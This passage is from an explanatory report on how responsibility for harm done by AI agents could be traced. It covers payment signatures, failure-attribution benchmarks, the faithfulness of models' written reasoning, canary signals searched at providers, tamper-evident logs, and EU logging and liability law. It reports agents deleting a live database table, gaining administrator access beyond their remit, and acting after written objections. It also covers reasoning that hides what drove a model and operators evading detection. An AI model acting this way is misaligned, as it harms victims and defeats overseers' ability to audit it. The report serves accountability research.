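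To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need the agent's session log and a copy of the product page as the agent received it. The mandates contain neither. They also do not show what the shop delivered, a gap that *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) identifies. If the agent had ordered the right boots and the shop had sent canvas ones, the signatures would again be valid, but Farah would need evidence from the delivery.

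Mastercard promises more than its specification covers. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, writes that the record will let all parties resolve disputes "quickly and fairly", but the specification puts dispute resolution out of scope. The promise is believable for a $220 purchase, or for a customer who falsely denies having authorised an agent. For Farah's $180, the bank and the shop would know that she had given permission but would still have to decide who should pay for the agent's mistake.

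### No known disputes, and one mistaken transfer

There appears to be no public report of anyone using these signatures or registries to resolve a dispute, chargeback or loss. Some cases may have gone unreported, because banks and merchants usually settle card disputes privately, but the schemes have had little time to produce any. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2. Santander and Mastercard announced a live payment by an agent in March 2026, but KYE Protocol notes that both companies described it as a pilot.

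The best-documented loss from an agent's payment involves a crypto wallet that Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave to an agent called Lobstar Wilde in February 2026. The wallet held $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL, and Pash told the agent to turn this into $1 million. According to ForkLog, strangers then created a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and directed fees to its wallet. When a user on X called "treasure David" asked the agent for 4 SOL, supposedly to pay for his uncle's medical treatment, it sent him all of its LOBSTAR tokens.

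The blockchain record establishes what was transferred. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports a transfer of about 52.4 million tokens, part of which the recipient sold for about $40,000. The dollar loss is less certain. Whale Alert valued the transfer at $441,788 and ForkLog at about $250,000.

The cause is disputed. Whale Alert reports that observers suspected an error with a decimal point or the interface. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) blames a session crash that made the agent lose track of its balance and mistake all its holdings for a recent purchase. According to ForkLog, the agent wrote that it had meant to send $4. That is hard to reconcile with Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026), which reports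 that it sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, because a thousandth of the transfer would have been worth between $250 and $442. The session log might settle the question, but the blockchain record would look the same for any of these causes.

The case also shows that tracing a wallet does not by itself identify the agent's operator. Anyone could follow the tokens from one address to another, but the addresses did not contain Pash's name. Reporters could connect the wallet to him because the agent was a public project with its own X account. If the operator had been anonymous, anyone could still have traced the transfers, but the transfers would not have shown whom to hold responsible.

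An agent's operator is easier to identify through a card scheme than on a blockchain, because a bank knows its cardholder and the card network registers the agent. Forkast reports on an initiative to trace operators across the separate systems of Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, a payments company. On a blockchain, identification usually depends on outside evidence, such as an exchange's customer records. This also applies to recipients. The blockchain shows that the recipient "treasure David" sold some of the tokens, but Pash would need another source to find out who he is.

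## Experiments on finding the responsible agent or step from logs

In several of the disputed cases, including Yue's inbox and Lobstar Wilde's transfer, the session log is missing. Researchers have tested how much an investigator could learn from such a log, using failed runs where the responsible agent or step was already identified. Most of the tests involve teams of agents that take different roles in one task and pass results to one another.

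### The Who&When dataset

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach that later experiments followed. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 runs in which a team of agents failed its task. Some runs come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and the rest from teams assembled by a program called CaptainAgent. Human annotators read each log and recorded the responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive error.

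An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones following from the correction. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. This is the but-for test applied to a single step, except that the annotators had to judge from the log what would have happened.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these runs, in which the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, the WebSurfer agent retrieved a table of rankings. At step 16, the Assistant agent compared the rankings and left out *Demon Slayer*, although the table included it. Step 19 gave the answer as five films instead of six. The annotators chose step 16 as the step responsible for the error. Someone who saw only the wrong total might have blamed WebSurfer for retrieving a bad table.

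Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of giving a log to a language model. In the first, the model reads the whole log at once and names the agent and the step. In the second, it reads one step at a time until it finds the decisive error. In the third, a binary search, it repeatedly chooses which half of the remaining log contains the error. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

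The responsible agent is easier to identify than the step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, one agent may act many times in a run, so a model can choose the wrong step and still get the agent right. But an engineer needs to know the step to fix the problem. Knowing only that Assistant was at fault would not show whether it had misread the table or made some other mistake.

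### How far the gap has closed

The highest scores published on all 184 runs by October 2026 appear to come from a preprint by Deng and colleagues, whose method identified the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the exact step in 52.7%. The gap between agent and step accuracy has fallen from about 39 percentage points to about 20. These figures are the developers' own.

The DeFA method first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then looks for steps that may have violated the task's requirements, traces where each problem came from and follows its effects through the rest of the run. Finally, a language model compares the candidate steps and judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. DeFA found the exact step in 48.9% and 50.0% of cases when two other language models replaced the best-performing one.

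DeFA's advantage mostly disappears when any answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct. By that measure, DeFA scored between 69.0% and 71.7%, while giving a model the whole log scored between 60.9% and 72.8%. An engineer who only wants to know where to start reading the log would gain little from DeFA's more elaborate method.

Some of the progress since 2025 may also have little to do with new methods. In Deng and colleagues' tests, reading the whole log at once found the exact step in at most 17.9% of the Who&When runs. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tried the same strategy and got 24.1% on the hand-designed teams and 50.0% on the program-assembled ones. Its model, Jev, picks from a list of possible answers instead of writing free text, which might explain part of the difference. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even on the same runs.

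*AgenTracer* instead trained a small model specifically for this task, using failures whose causes its developers had established by replaying runs and inserting faults. It reports that the model beat much larger commercial models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

Guo and colleagues' own method checks whether each step that relies on information from an earlier step used it properly. Among the ordinary failures in Who&When, a decision the method flagged as a misuse of information was the decisive error only 11.9% of the time. Other mistakes may have made no difference to the result, or a later step may have corrected them. An investigator who finds an agent's mistake in a log may therefore not have found the cause of the harm.

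### Errors that researchers insert

*Who&When Pro*, a larger successor, contains deliberately created failures. Its developers replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen point, insert an error there and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep only the runs in which the error turns success into failure, and the collection contains 12,326 of these from 15 agent frameworks. The developers know which step they changed and that the change mattered, so they don't need an annotator to judge which step was responsible.

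The table compares results on these inserted errors with results on failures that arose naturally. DyLAN and MetaGPT are other designs for teams of agents.

| Runs tested | Errors | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all runs | Natural | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, hand-designed teams | Natural | BLADE | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, program-assembled teams | Natural | BLADE | 66.7% | 54.0% |
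| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Inserted | BLADE | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Inserted | BLADE | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Inserted | BLADE | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Inserted | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

When errors are inserted, accuracy at finding the responsible step is now almost equal to accuracy at finding the responsible agent. DeFA's two scores in the last row are not strictly comparable, though, because its agent score covers only 89 of the 300 runs. Among Magentic-One runs, BLADE found the exact step in 80.9% of those with inserted errors but only 31.0% of those that failed naturally. Inserted errors are probably easier to spot, although the tasks may also differ in difficulty.

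Some inserted errors also leave accidental traces. Guo and colleagues found that Magentic-One keeps a separate list of its lead agent's instructions, which still contained the original instruction after the developers had inserted a faulty one. In 636 of 811 runs, the inserted error was the only event that did not match the list. The DyLAN and MetaGPT logs recorded which turns the developers had changed. Guo and colleagues removed all this information before testing, so it doesn't explain their high scores.

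*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found that logs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, contain no written reasoning after the inserted error. A program that always picked the last step with reasoning would be right 99.7% of the time without understanding anything about the game. Deng and colleagues' 300 runs include some from ALFAgent, so such cues may have contributed to DeFA's 80.3%.

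### When experts disagree about the answer

People who label natural failures don't always agree on which agent or step was responsible. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts independently label 220 failed runs for a benchmark called TraceElephant. The experts' agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They settled uncertain cases by discussion. People, like models, find the step harder to identify than the agent. When a model disagrees with the final label, it may have chosen an answer that one of the experts also preferred.

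Benchmarks can also define responsibility differently. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 5, and a fact-checking agent misses it at step 7. Correcting either step would have saved the run. Under Who&When's definition, step 5 is responsible because it came first. Chen and colleagues would select step 7, because the run was still recoverable until the checker failed. The log is the same in both cases, and a more accurate model could not resolve the disagreement, which resembles the one over Ana's faulty script and Bram's approval.

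*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible attributions, and that earlier findings of poor performance mostly reflect benchmarks that accept only one. The experts' disagreements support the first claim. But when a failure has several defensible attributions, its log is a poor basis for blaming a single agent.

A benchmark can avoid the argument about labels by testing whether a proposed diagnosis leads to a working repair. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses by replaying the run with an intervention, and points out that an effective intervention need not address the earliest cause. In the example above, a better checker at step 7 would prevent the failure but leave the false claim at step 5 in place. This test is sensible for an engineer but would be less useful to a court, which may care who made the first mistake.

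### What missing records cost

Chen and colleagues' most useful result for investigators comes from comparing more and less complete versions of the same logs. They ran the same method on each version and measured how often it found the right agent and step. The "inputs" are everything each agent received before it acted, and the "run description" covers the agents' settings and the system's design.

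| Record available | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, inputs and run description | 66% | 30% |
| Without the run description | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Removing the inputs and run description cut the score for identifying the responsible step almost in half, but cut the score for identifying the agent by less than a fifth. An agent's role often suggests that it was involved, but a reader needs to see a table to tell that the agent misused it. Who&When's own logs contain only the agents' outputs. Chen and colleagues judge that developers could not reliably attribute the failure from those logs in at least 21% of its runs.

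The figures in the table come from tests in which the method also had the correct answer to the agents' task. Without that answer, the scores with full records fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. Someone investigating a deleted database table has a similar advantage because the harm is already known, but someone investigating bad financial advice may not know what good advice would have been.

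Chen and colleagues also tested whether a method did better when it could rerun parts of the failed runs to check the candidates it had picked from the log. The reruns raised the step score only from 30.3% to 33.3%, and the agent score by less than one point. This small gain is discouraging for HANSARD, whose higher tiers of evidence depend on replays. But the method reran only those candidates, so it could not have confirmed a cause that wasn't among them. A more exhaustive search might do better, though it would take more computation.

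### From failed tasks to real harm

These benchmarks test whether a method can identify the recorded agent or component that caused a failure, on the assumption that one of them did. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs and excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. An investigator cannot exclude such cases in advance, and a method that must always name an agent would wrongly blame one in each of them. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a benchmark for mathematical solutions, ProcessBench, that allows "no error" as an answer.

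Human participants create a larger problem. Part of the cause of Amazon's outage may have been an engineer's broad permissions, which somebody granted before the agent started, so no step in the agent's run corresponds to that decision. A method that picked the step most likely to be responsible from Kiro's log would therefore support the "agent error" side of the dispute, because the other side's evidence is outside the log. The benchmarks also record which agent took each step. In Yue's mailbox and at the online shop, people and agents shared a login, so an investigator would first have to establish who took each step.

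Longer runs are also harder to trace. BLADE found the exact step in 78.8% of Magentic-One runs with four to seven agent steps, but only 56.1% of longer ones. Only 22 of the 995 Who&When and Magentic-One runs exceeded Jev's limit of about 32,000 tokens, while many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens. Some of those transcripts also contained false entries, and the AI analysts that Wijk and colleagues used made mistakes interpreting them.

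The benchmark scores don't measure the odds of success in a real investigation, because a human investigator can interview the people involved or look for a second log that confirms the first, and benchmarks normally allow neither. The scores are more useful for comparing methods and records under the same conditions. They also give a reason not to blame anyone based only on a model's answer, since models often pick the wrong agent even when the log is short, correctly labelled and free of false entries.

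### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

A log can identify the responsible step without showing why the agent took it. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack and of Anthropic's three incidents looked for explanations in the models' written reasoning. Experimenters can test how well such reasoning reflects what drove a model's answer by asking a question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, they can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

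The results depend heavily on the kind of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. So if the shop's agent found the live server's address in a configuration file and treated it as a helpful hint, its reasoning might never mention the file, even though the file caused the deletion.

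Other experimenters cut a model's reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer after losing most of its reasoning, the missing text probably had little effect on the answer. *Lie to Me* reports that researchers have tested Claude models this way. It also reports a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That comparison used only multiple-choice exam questions and only one kind of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user.

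Puzzles and exam questions are very different from an agent's run of several hours. A model can often answer a short question without writing out its reasoning, but it may need a written plan to break into a server, and that plan would then help produce the attack. In a 2025 post for METR, Von Arx, Deng and colleagues argued that written reasoning may be highly informative even where it counts as "unfaithful". This seems right for questions about how an agent carried something out. It is less reassuring about motive, because an agent can follow a written plan that doesn't reveal why it chose that plan.

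An investigator should therefore give more weight to what the reasoning contains than to what it omits. For example, Mythos 5's written objection to publishing its package shows that the concern had come up before the model acted. Its later argument that it was in a simulation is weaker evidence of why it went ahead, since it might have done so anyway. If the reasoning had not mentioned a simulation, the idea could still have played a part. *Lie to Me* notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors, and that models from different families vary sharply in this respect.

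*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how a model's reasoning and final answer can also diverge. A log that keeps only an agent's final messages may therefore omit evidence that the reasoning contained.

The best check is to remove the suspected influence, as the experimenters do, and run the agent again. If the shop corrected the configuration file and its agent never touched the live table in many reruns, that would be good evidence that the file mattered, whatever the agent had written.

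### Finding the right session at a provider

All of these methods start with a log, which the victim of a stranger's agent usually lacks. The planted content with which Chocron and colleagues hope to close the observability gap is a distinctive signal that they call a canary. Their protocol works as follows:

1. An authority acting for the victim places the signal in content that the agent will read.
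2. It notes when the agent reads that content.
3. It sends the signal and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and produces a ranked list of matches with their accounts, for its own staff or the authority to review.

The simplest signal is an unusual string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. If the operator does nothing to interfere, the provider can search for an exact match. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they put in a conversation, and every random identifier they put in a server's responses during hacking exercises. Strings on web pages are harder to trace because agents often shorten or summarise a page before it reaches the model. For the eight best types of visible string, more than 60% still got through when a language model extracted the page's content.

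Exact strings can fail to match by accident, for example when a voice agent's transcription software mishears a code. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use combinations of broader properties, such as the caller's mood and the topic of a conversation, or the purpose and layout of a web page. The authority secretly picks a few properties from a list of about 30 and works them into the content. The provider runs a classifier over each session and reports a match if it finds enough of them. Requiring more properties reduces false matches but makes the provider miss more of the right sessions.

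| Setting | Properties required for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% |

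Even a small error rate produces many false matches in a large search. If 10,000 conversations were active in the window and one belonged to the agent, the first setting in the table would probably find it, along with about 150 others. The stricter setting would return only about 20 others but would miss the right conversation one time in five. Such a match is reason to examine a conversation, but it is far from enough to suspend or accuse the owner. An exact match on a long random code is much stronger evidence because another conversation is very unlikely to contain the same code.

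The detection rates may also be somewhat too high. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier had more text in which to find the properties. The false-match rate for the hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions, so one extra match would have raised it by about 0.7 percentage points.

Chocron and colleagues timed only the search for exact strings. In tests of 2,000 to 13,000 web documents, the time increased in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the tokenised text that providers already store took about half as long as searching character by character. The amount of work for a provider therefore depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of its archive. Searching for broader properties takes more work because the provider must run the classifier on every active session and briefly keep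 the data the classifier needs.

Some operators will try to avoid being traced, and exact strings are unreliable against them. With five properties and the table's thresholds of three or four, an operator who knew the list of possible properties reduced detection to 93.9% for web pages, 71.4% for hacking exercises and 19.2% for conversations. In related tests, evasion also made the agents worse at their tasks.

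Even when nobody resists, the protocol requires a hosted model, an agent that is still active, and an authority that can contact that agent or predict what it will read next. For example, Services Australia could not have planted anything in September for an agent that had visited its portal in June.

This last limit may be partly avoidable. Chocron and colleagues define an exact signal to include any sufficiently long piece of text that the agent read and that no other session in the window contains. When the stranger's agent deleted the shop's customer table, the database may have sent back a distinctive reply. If so, the shop could ask the police to have providers search their logs for that text at 14:03, without having planted anything. This would work only if the agent's software had passed the reply to the model and the provider still had the log. Chocron and colleagues tested only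 signals they had planted themselves.

The search also works only if the provider keeps logs linked to accounts, runs the search honestly and does not warn the operator. If the provider finds the session, it has identified only an account, which could be stolen or registered under a false name. Chocron and colleagues ran their tests on synthetic conversations, public web pages and their own hacking exercises, so the protocol has not yet been tested on a commercial provider's traffic.

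## Proposed rules for keeping, protecting and disclosing agent records

Every tracing method described so far fails if nobody kept a usable record, or if the people under suspicion could have changed it. Developers, standards bodies and lawmakers have proposed rules to prevent this. Some would protect logs from editing, and others would require each agent to have a named owner, set a minimum period for keeping its logs or let a court demand them. As of October 2026, most of these rules are still drafts, and the relevant duties in the two main European laws do not yet apply.

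### Detecting later edits

Changing one character of some data completely changes its hash, the short code that AP2's payment mandates also use. A hash-chained log uses this property to tie each entry to the one before it. halo-record, an open-source Python package for recording what agents do, builds its chain in three steps:

1. It adds the previous entry's hash to the new entry. The first entry gets 64 zeros instead.
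2. It rewrites the new entry in a standard format, so that the same data always produces the same text.
3. It calculates the hash of that text and stores it with the entry.

For the online shop's deleted table, the log might contain the three entries below. The four-character hashes are invented, and real ones have 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:03:02, agent reads the configuration file | 0000 | 4b1e |
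| 2 | 14:03:12, agent deletes the table `customers` | 4b1e | 9c70 |
| 3 | 14:03:20, agent reports that it has finished | 9c70 | e25a |

Suppose an engineer later changes `customers` to `customers_test` in entry 2. Recalculating that entry's hash now gives 31df, which does not match the stored 9c70. If the engineer replaces the stored hash as well, the check fails at entry 3, which still lists 9c70 as the previous hash. But the engineer can also update entry 3 and recalculate its hash, which changes from e25a to 77c4, and the chain is consistent again. Anyone who can write to the file can do all of this, because the calculation needs no secret key. Only a copy of e25a that the engineer could not change would expose the edit.

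Deleting entry 3 is easier still, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without it.

A chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the agent's software had recorded `customers_test` from the start, every hash would match. If it had never written entry 2, it would have linked entry 3 directly to entry 1, and the file would look complete. A hash chain would have preserved the false tool-call records in the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack.

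Numbering the entries helps a little. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, numbers each entry and reports whether a break comes from a missing number, a wrong previous hash or altered content. But numbering can't reveal an action that never reached the recorder, because that action gets no number. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose signing the session logs behind each code commit and acknowledge that signatures have the same limits.

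### Copies that the operator cannot rewrite

Giving an outsider a copy of a chain's latest hash makes later rewriting detectable. In halo-record, this outsider is called a witness and receives only the number of entries and the last hash, so the shop would send "3" and "e25a". The log's contents stay on the shop's machines. If the engineer later rewrote or shortened the log, it would no longer match the witness's copy.

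Whoever runs the witness has to be independent of the company that keeps the log. The developers of hark, another open-source recorder, say that a hash chain signed by the operator "proves nothing against the operator", who can throw away a run, rewrite it and sign the result. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise argues that if the same organisation runs the agents and the log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation, even when the log is append-only, meaning that it is supposed to accept new entries but no changes.

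Even an independent log keeper could show different versions of a log to different people. *NovaFabric* (2026) calls this a split view, a problem already known from the public logs of website security certificates. A company might give the police one version and its customer another, each internally consistent. *NovaFabric* proposes that several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it. The company would then have to get the witnesses to sign both versions.

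halo-record's documentation presents its witness as proof that a log is complete, which goes too far. The witness can show that entries it had already counted are still there. It can't reveal an action that the software never recorded, or an entry that somebody deleted before the next count reached the witness. If the shop sent a count once a day, at midnight, someone could remove entry 2 that afternoon and rebuild the chain without leaving a mismatch.

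It also matters who writes the log. Zorz (2026) notes in *Halo-record* that the package sits inside the agent. The agent can't reach the witness's copy, but it may be able to reach the recorder. hark runs separately from the agent, routes all of the agent's network traffic through its recorder, and gives the agent no permission to write to the log. HANSARD, the forensic design by Sardianos and colleagues described earlier, would keep the recorders' signing keys in protected hardware and continuously publish hashes to an outside log. Such isolation would matter for agents like those at OpenAI that gained administrator access to an internal server.

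Most of these claims come from the people who built the tools. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told Zorz that its users were mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. He hopes to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in arguing for witnesses, though the argument is sound.

### Checking a log against an independent record

An investigator needs a second record that the agent doesn't write to find actions that the agent's log left out. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. Zhao argues that nobody can check this claim until the firm specifies the exact policy, the period, the records that would settle it and who writes each record. The rewritten claim is that before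 the agent sent each external email with an attachment in March, a signed-in person had approved a grant, which is a permission that names the recipient and the file.

Three systems keep the relevant records. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server issues and records the grants, and a mail gateway records every external delivery. Three of the emails turn out differently:

| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Finding |
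|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | A person approved that grant before the email left | Complied |
| tx-23 | Shows a confirmation in the agent's chat window but names no grant | Complete for the period and contains no matching grant | Violated |
| tx-31 | Names no grant and lacks the ID that links it to the other logs | Lost for that hour | Undecidable |

The gateway's log shows that the first two emails went out with the files the agent recorded. The violation in tx-23 disproves the firm's claim about March, whatever happened to tx-31. Proving the claim would have been much harder, because an auditor would have had to match every delivery in the log to a valid grant.

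tx-23 is the case that a careless auditor would get wrong, since somebody did click "confirm". But the agent's own software recorded the click, and nothing tied it to a permission that a separate system had issued. Zhao quotes a draft internet standard under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". A record of this kind would answer part of the dispute over Amazon's Kiro, namely whether the engineer had approved the deletion. It would not show whether the engineer understood the request, and Zhao lists the approver's understanding among the things that remain out of reach.

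This approach requires a point that every relevant action must pass through. Many firms have one for email, but an agent running shell commands on a developer's laptop may delete local files and leave no record outside its own log.

### An identifier tied to an owner

A complete and unaltered log can still fail to identify the actor, as the shop's shared login `reports` showed. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites estimates that accounts used by software outnumber human accounts in companies by more than 80 to one. It also asserts that most organisations cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm.

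Proposals to fix this generally give each agent its own identifier and have it act "on behalf of" a named person without impersonating them. The agent's credential should cover only the task, expire soon and be unusable by any other agent. The shop's database log could then have recorded which agent was acting for which engineer. That would have identified the engineer's account that started the task, though someone else could have been using the engineer's unlocked computer.

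AIMS, the draft standard that Zhao quotes, comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It builds on OAuth, the system that lets an app use someone's account without learning the password. AIMS distinguishes permission that a person approved from permission that an agent obtained on its own behalf, so an investigator could see whether a person was involved.

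Kainan and Hershman's format for signed evidence requires every record to name an accountable owner by login or email address, but the agent's own identifier and the names of any human reviewers are optional. Investigators would therefore always be able to trace a commit to a person who has to answer for it, but they might not be able to identify the particular agent or tell whether anyone had reviewed the work.

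Permanent identifiers are impractical for many agents because software may create, copy and delete an agent within minutes. Temporary credentials avoid this problem if the log links each one to the session that created it. Kainan and Hershman's format has a field for the parent session, but it too is optional. If agent A starts agent B and the field is empty, an investigator would see only B, as in Nian and colleagues' example of a broken chain.

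China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, deployment method and declared capabilities. Those details would help identify the product, but the platform would also need to list the operator to show who was running it.

Identifiers don't help much when an agent avoids presenting them. In the Hugging Face attack, the logs showed valid names that belonged to the wrong people, because the attack used leaked credentials. Identifiers are more useful for tracing the shop's accident, where nobody was trying to hide, than for tracing a stranger who stole the shop's login.

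### Retention periods and late discovery

Records also have to last until somebody asks for them. But OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep business customers' prompts and responses for no more than 30 days, and may keep none under a zero-retention agreement.

Keeping records for thirty days would have been enough for AISI's incident and the Hugging Face attack. It would have been too short for the access to the Australian Medicare portal, which came to light after about two months, and the earliest of Anthropic's three incidents, which came to light after about three. OpenAI and Anthropic could still investigate because they had kept the transcripts of their own runs. If a customer had been running the agent on default terms, the provider would probably have had no records left.

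A six-month period would have covered all four incidents, which is some support for keeping logs for six months rather than one. But these incidents were eventually found, and nobody knows how many others surfaced after the logs were gone or never surfaced. The problem is likely to be worse for vulnerable code, which can sit in a project for years before anyone exploits it.

Firewall logs, which few people think of as agent records, may be the first to disappear. Brandy Wityak, the incident responder, told Help Net Security that firewall records of employees' connections to services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's are often gone before her team arrives. A company investigating an unknown agent on its own network could use such records to identify which provider to ask. If it did so on day 40, the provider's 30-day log would already be gone.

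A fixed retention period works badly when harm is slow to appear. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period with extensions for risky uses and open investigations, which would keep fewer harmless records than a six-month period for everyone. But an investigation can extend the period only if it starts before the period ends.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the main law on such logs, but its logging duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. Article 12, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must support three purposes: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after it goes on sale, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. These purposes do not include helping a victim find out who was running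 an agent.

The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the developer must decide which events are relevant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the law as prescribing outcomes and leaving the technical design open. A hash chain would be one way to protect the logs, but the article doesn't require any tamper evidence.

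*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even detailed system logs can miss the cause of a failure, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor human oversight, as when Bram approved the faulty script.

Two further articles set how long logs must be kept. Article 19 applies to the provider, defined in this law as the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. *Right to History* (2026) gives the minimum period as six months. Article 26(6) applies to the deployer, meaning anyone who uses the system professionally. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says deployers must keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. This duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, and other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change the period. Banks and other financial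 institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Article 26 also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It does not require the deployer to inform the victim, so under this rule an organisation in Services Australia's position might still have had to wait for someone to tell it about the incident.

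None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* page, the high-risk rules now start on two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain systems for law enforcement and recruitment.
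- 2 August 2028 for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

Most of the agents in this account would remain outside these rules after both dates. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a system is high-risk if Annex III lists its use, or if it is an Annex I product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a system may not qualify even in an area that Annex III lists. Writing code, sorting a mailbox and buying boots are not listed uses. Agents for such tasks may still have to mark synthetic content and tell people that they are dealing with AI, but those transparency duties do not require a log. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that systems with significant real-world effects could therefore escape the Act's main obligations.

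According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the amendment moved AI in machinery out of the full high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 19, into the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who run agents at home for personal, non-professional use. *Right to History* points out that on personal hardware no central provider controls the log. MJ Rathbun's operator may have been in roughly this position. The paper proposes that people be entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their machines. Such a record would have helped Summer Yue find out what happened to her email. It would have done little for Scott Shambaugh, because the operator, not the victim, would have held it.

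### Withheld evidence in product liability cases

The AI Act deals mainly with duties to authorities. A victim seeking compensation may find the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products more useful, because it treats software as a product. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

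Suppose Goran buys a personal agent in 2027 and asks it to remove duplicate photographs from his computer. The next day his family pictures are gone. He normally has to prove that the agent was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. His only evidence is an empty folder and a screenshot of the agent's last message, because the manufacturer has the logs.

Goran can seek the logs under Article 9. If he presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which could matter a great deal for a transcript of a million tokens. The manufacturer can also ask the court to make Goran disclose evidence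 he holds, such as his computer's file history.

If the company does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the agent was defective. This presumption alone doesn't establish that the defect deleted the photographs. But once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Missing photographs would be consistent with a defect in an agent that deletes files.

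Goran could also obtain a presumption of defectiveness by showing an obvious malfunction during normal use, or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the damage he suffered. The lack of a working log in a high-risk system might count as such a breach, if a court accepted that Article 12 of the AI Act was that kind of requirement.

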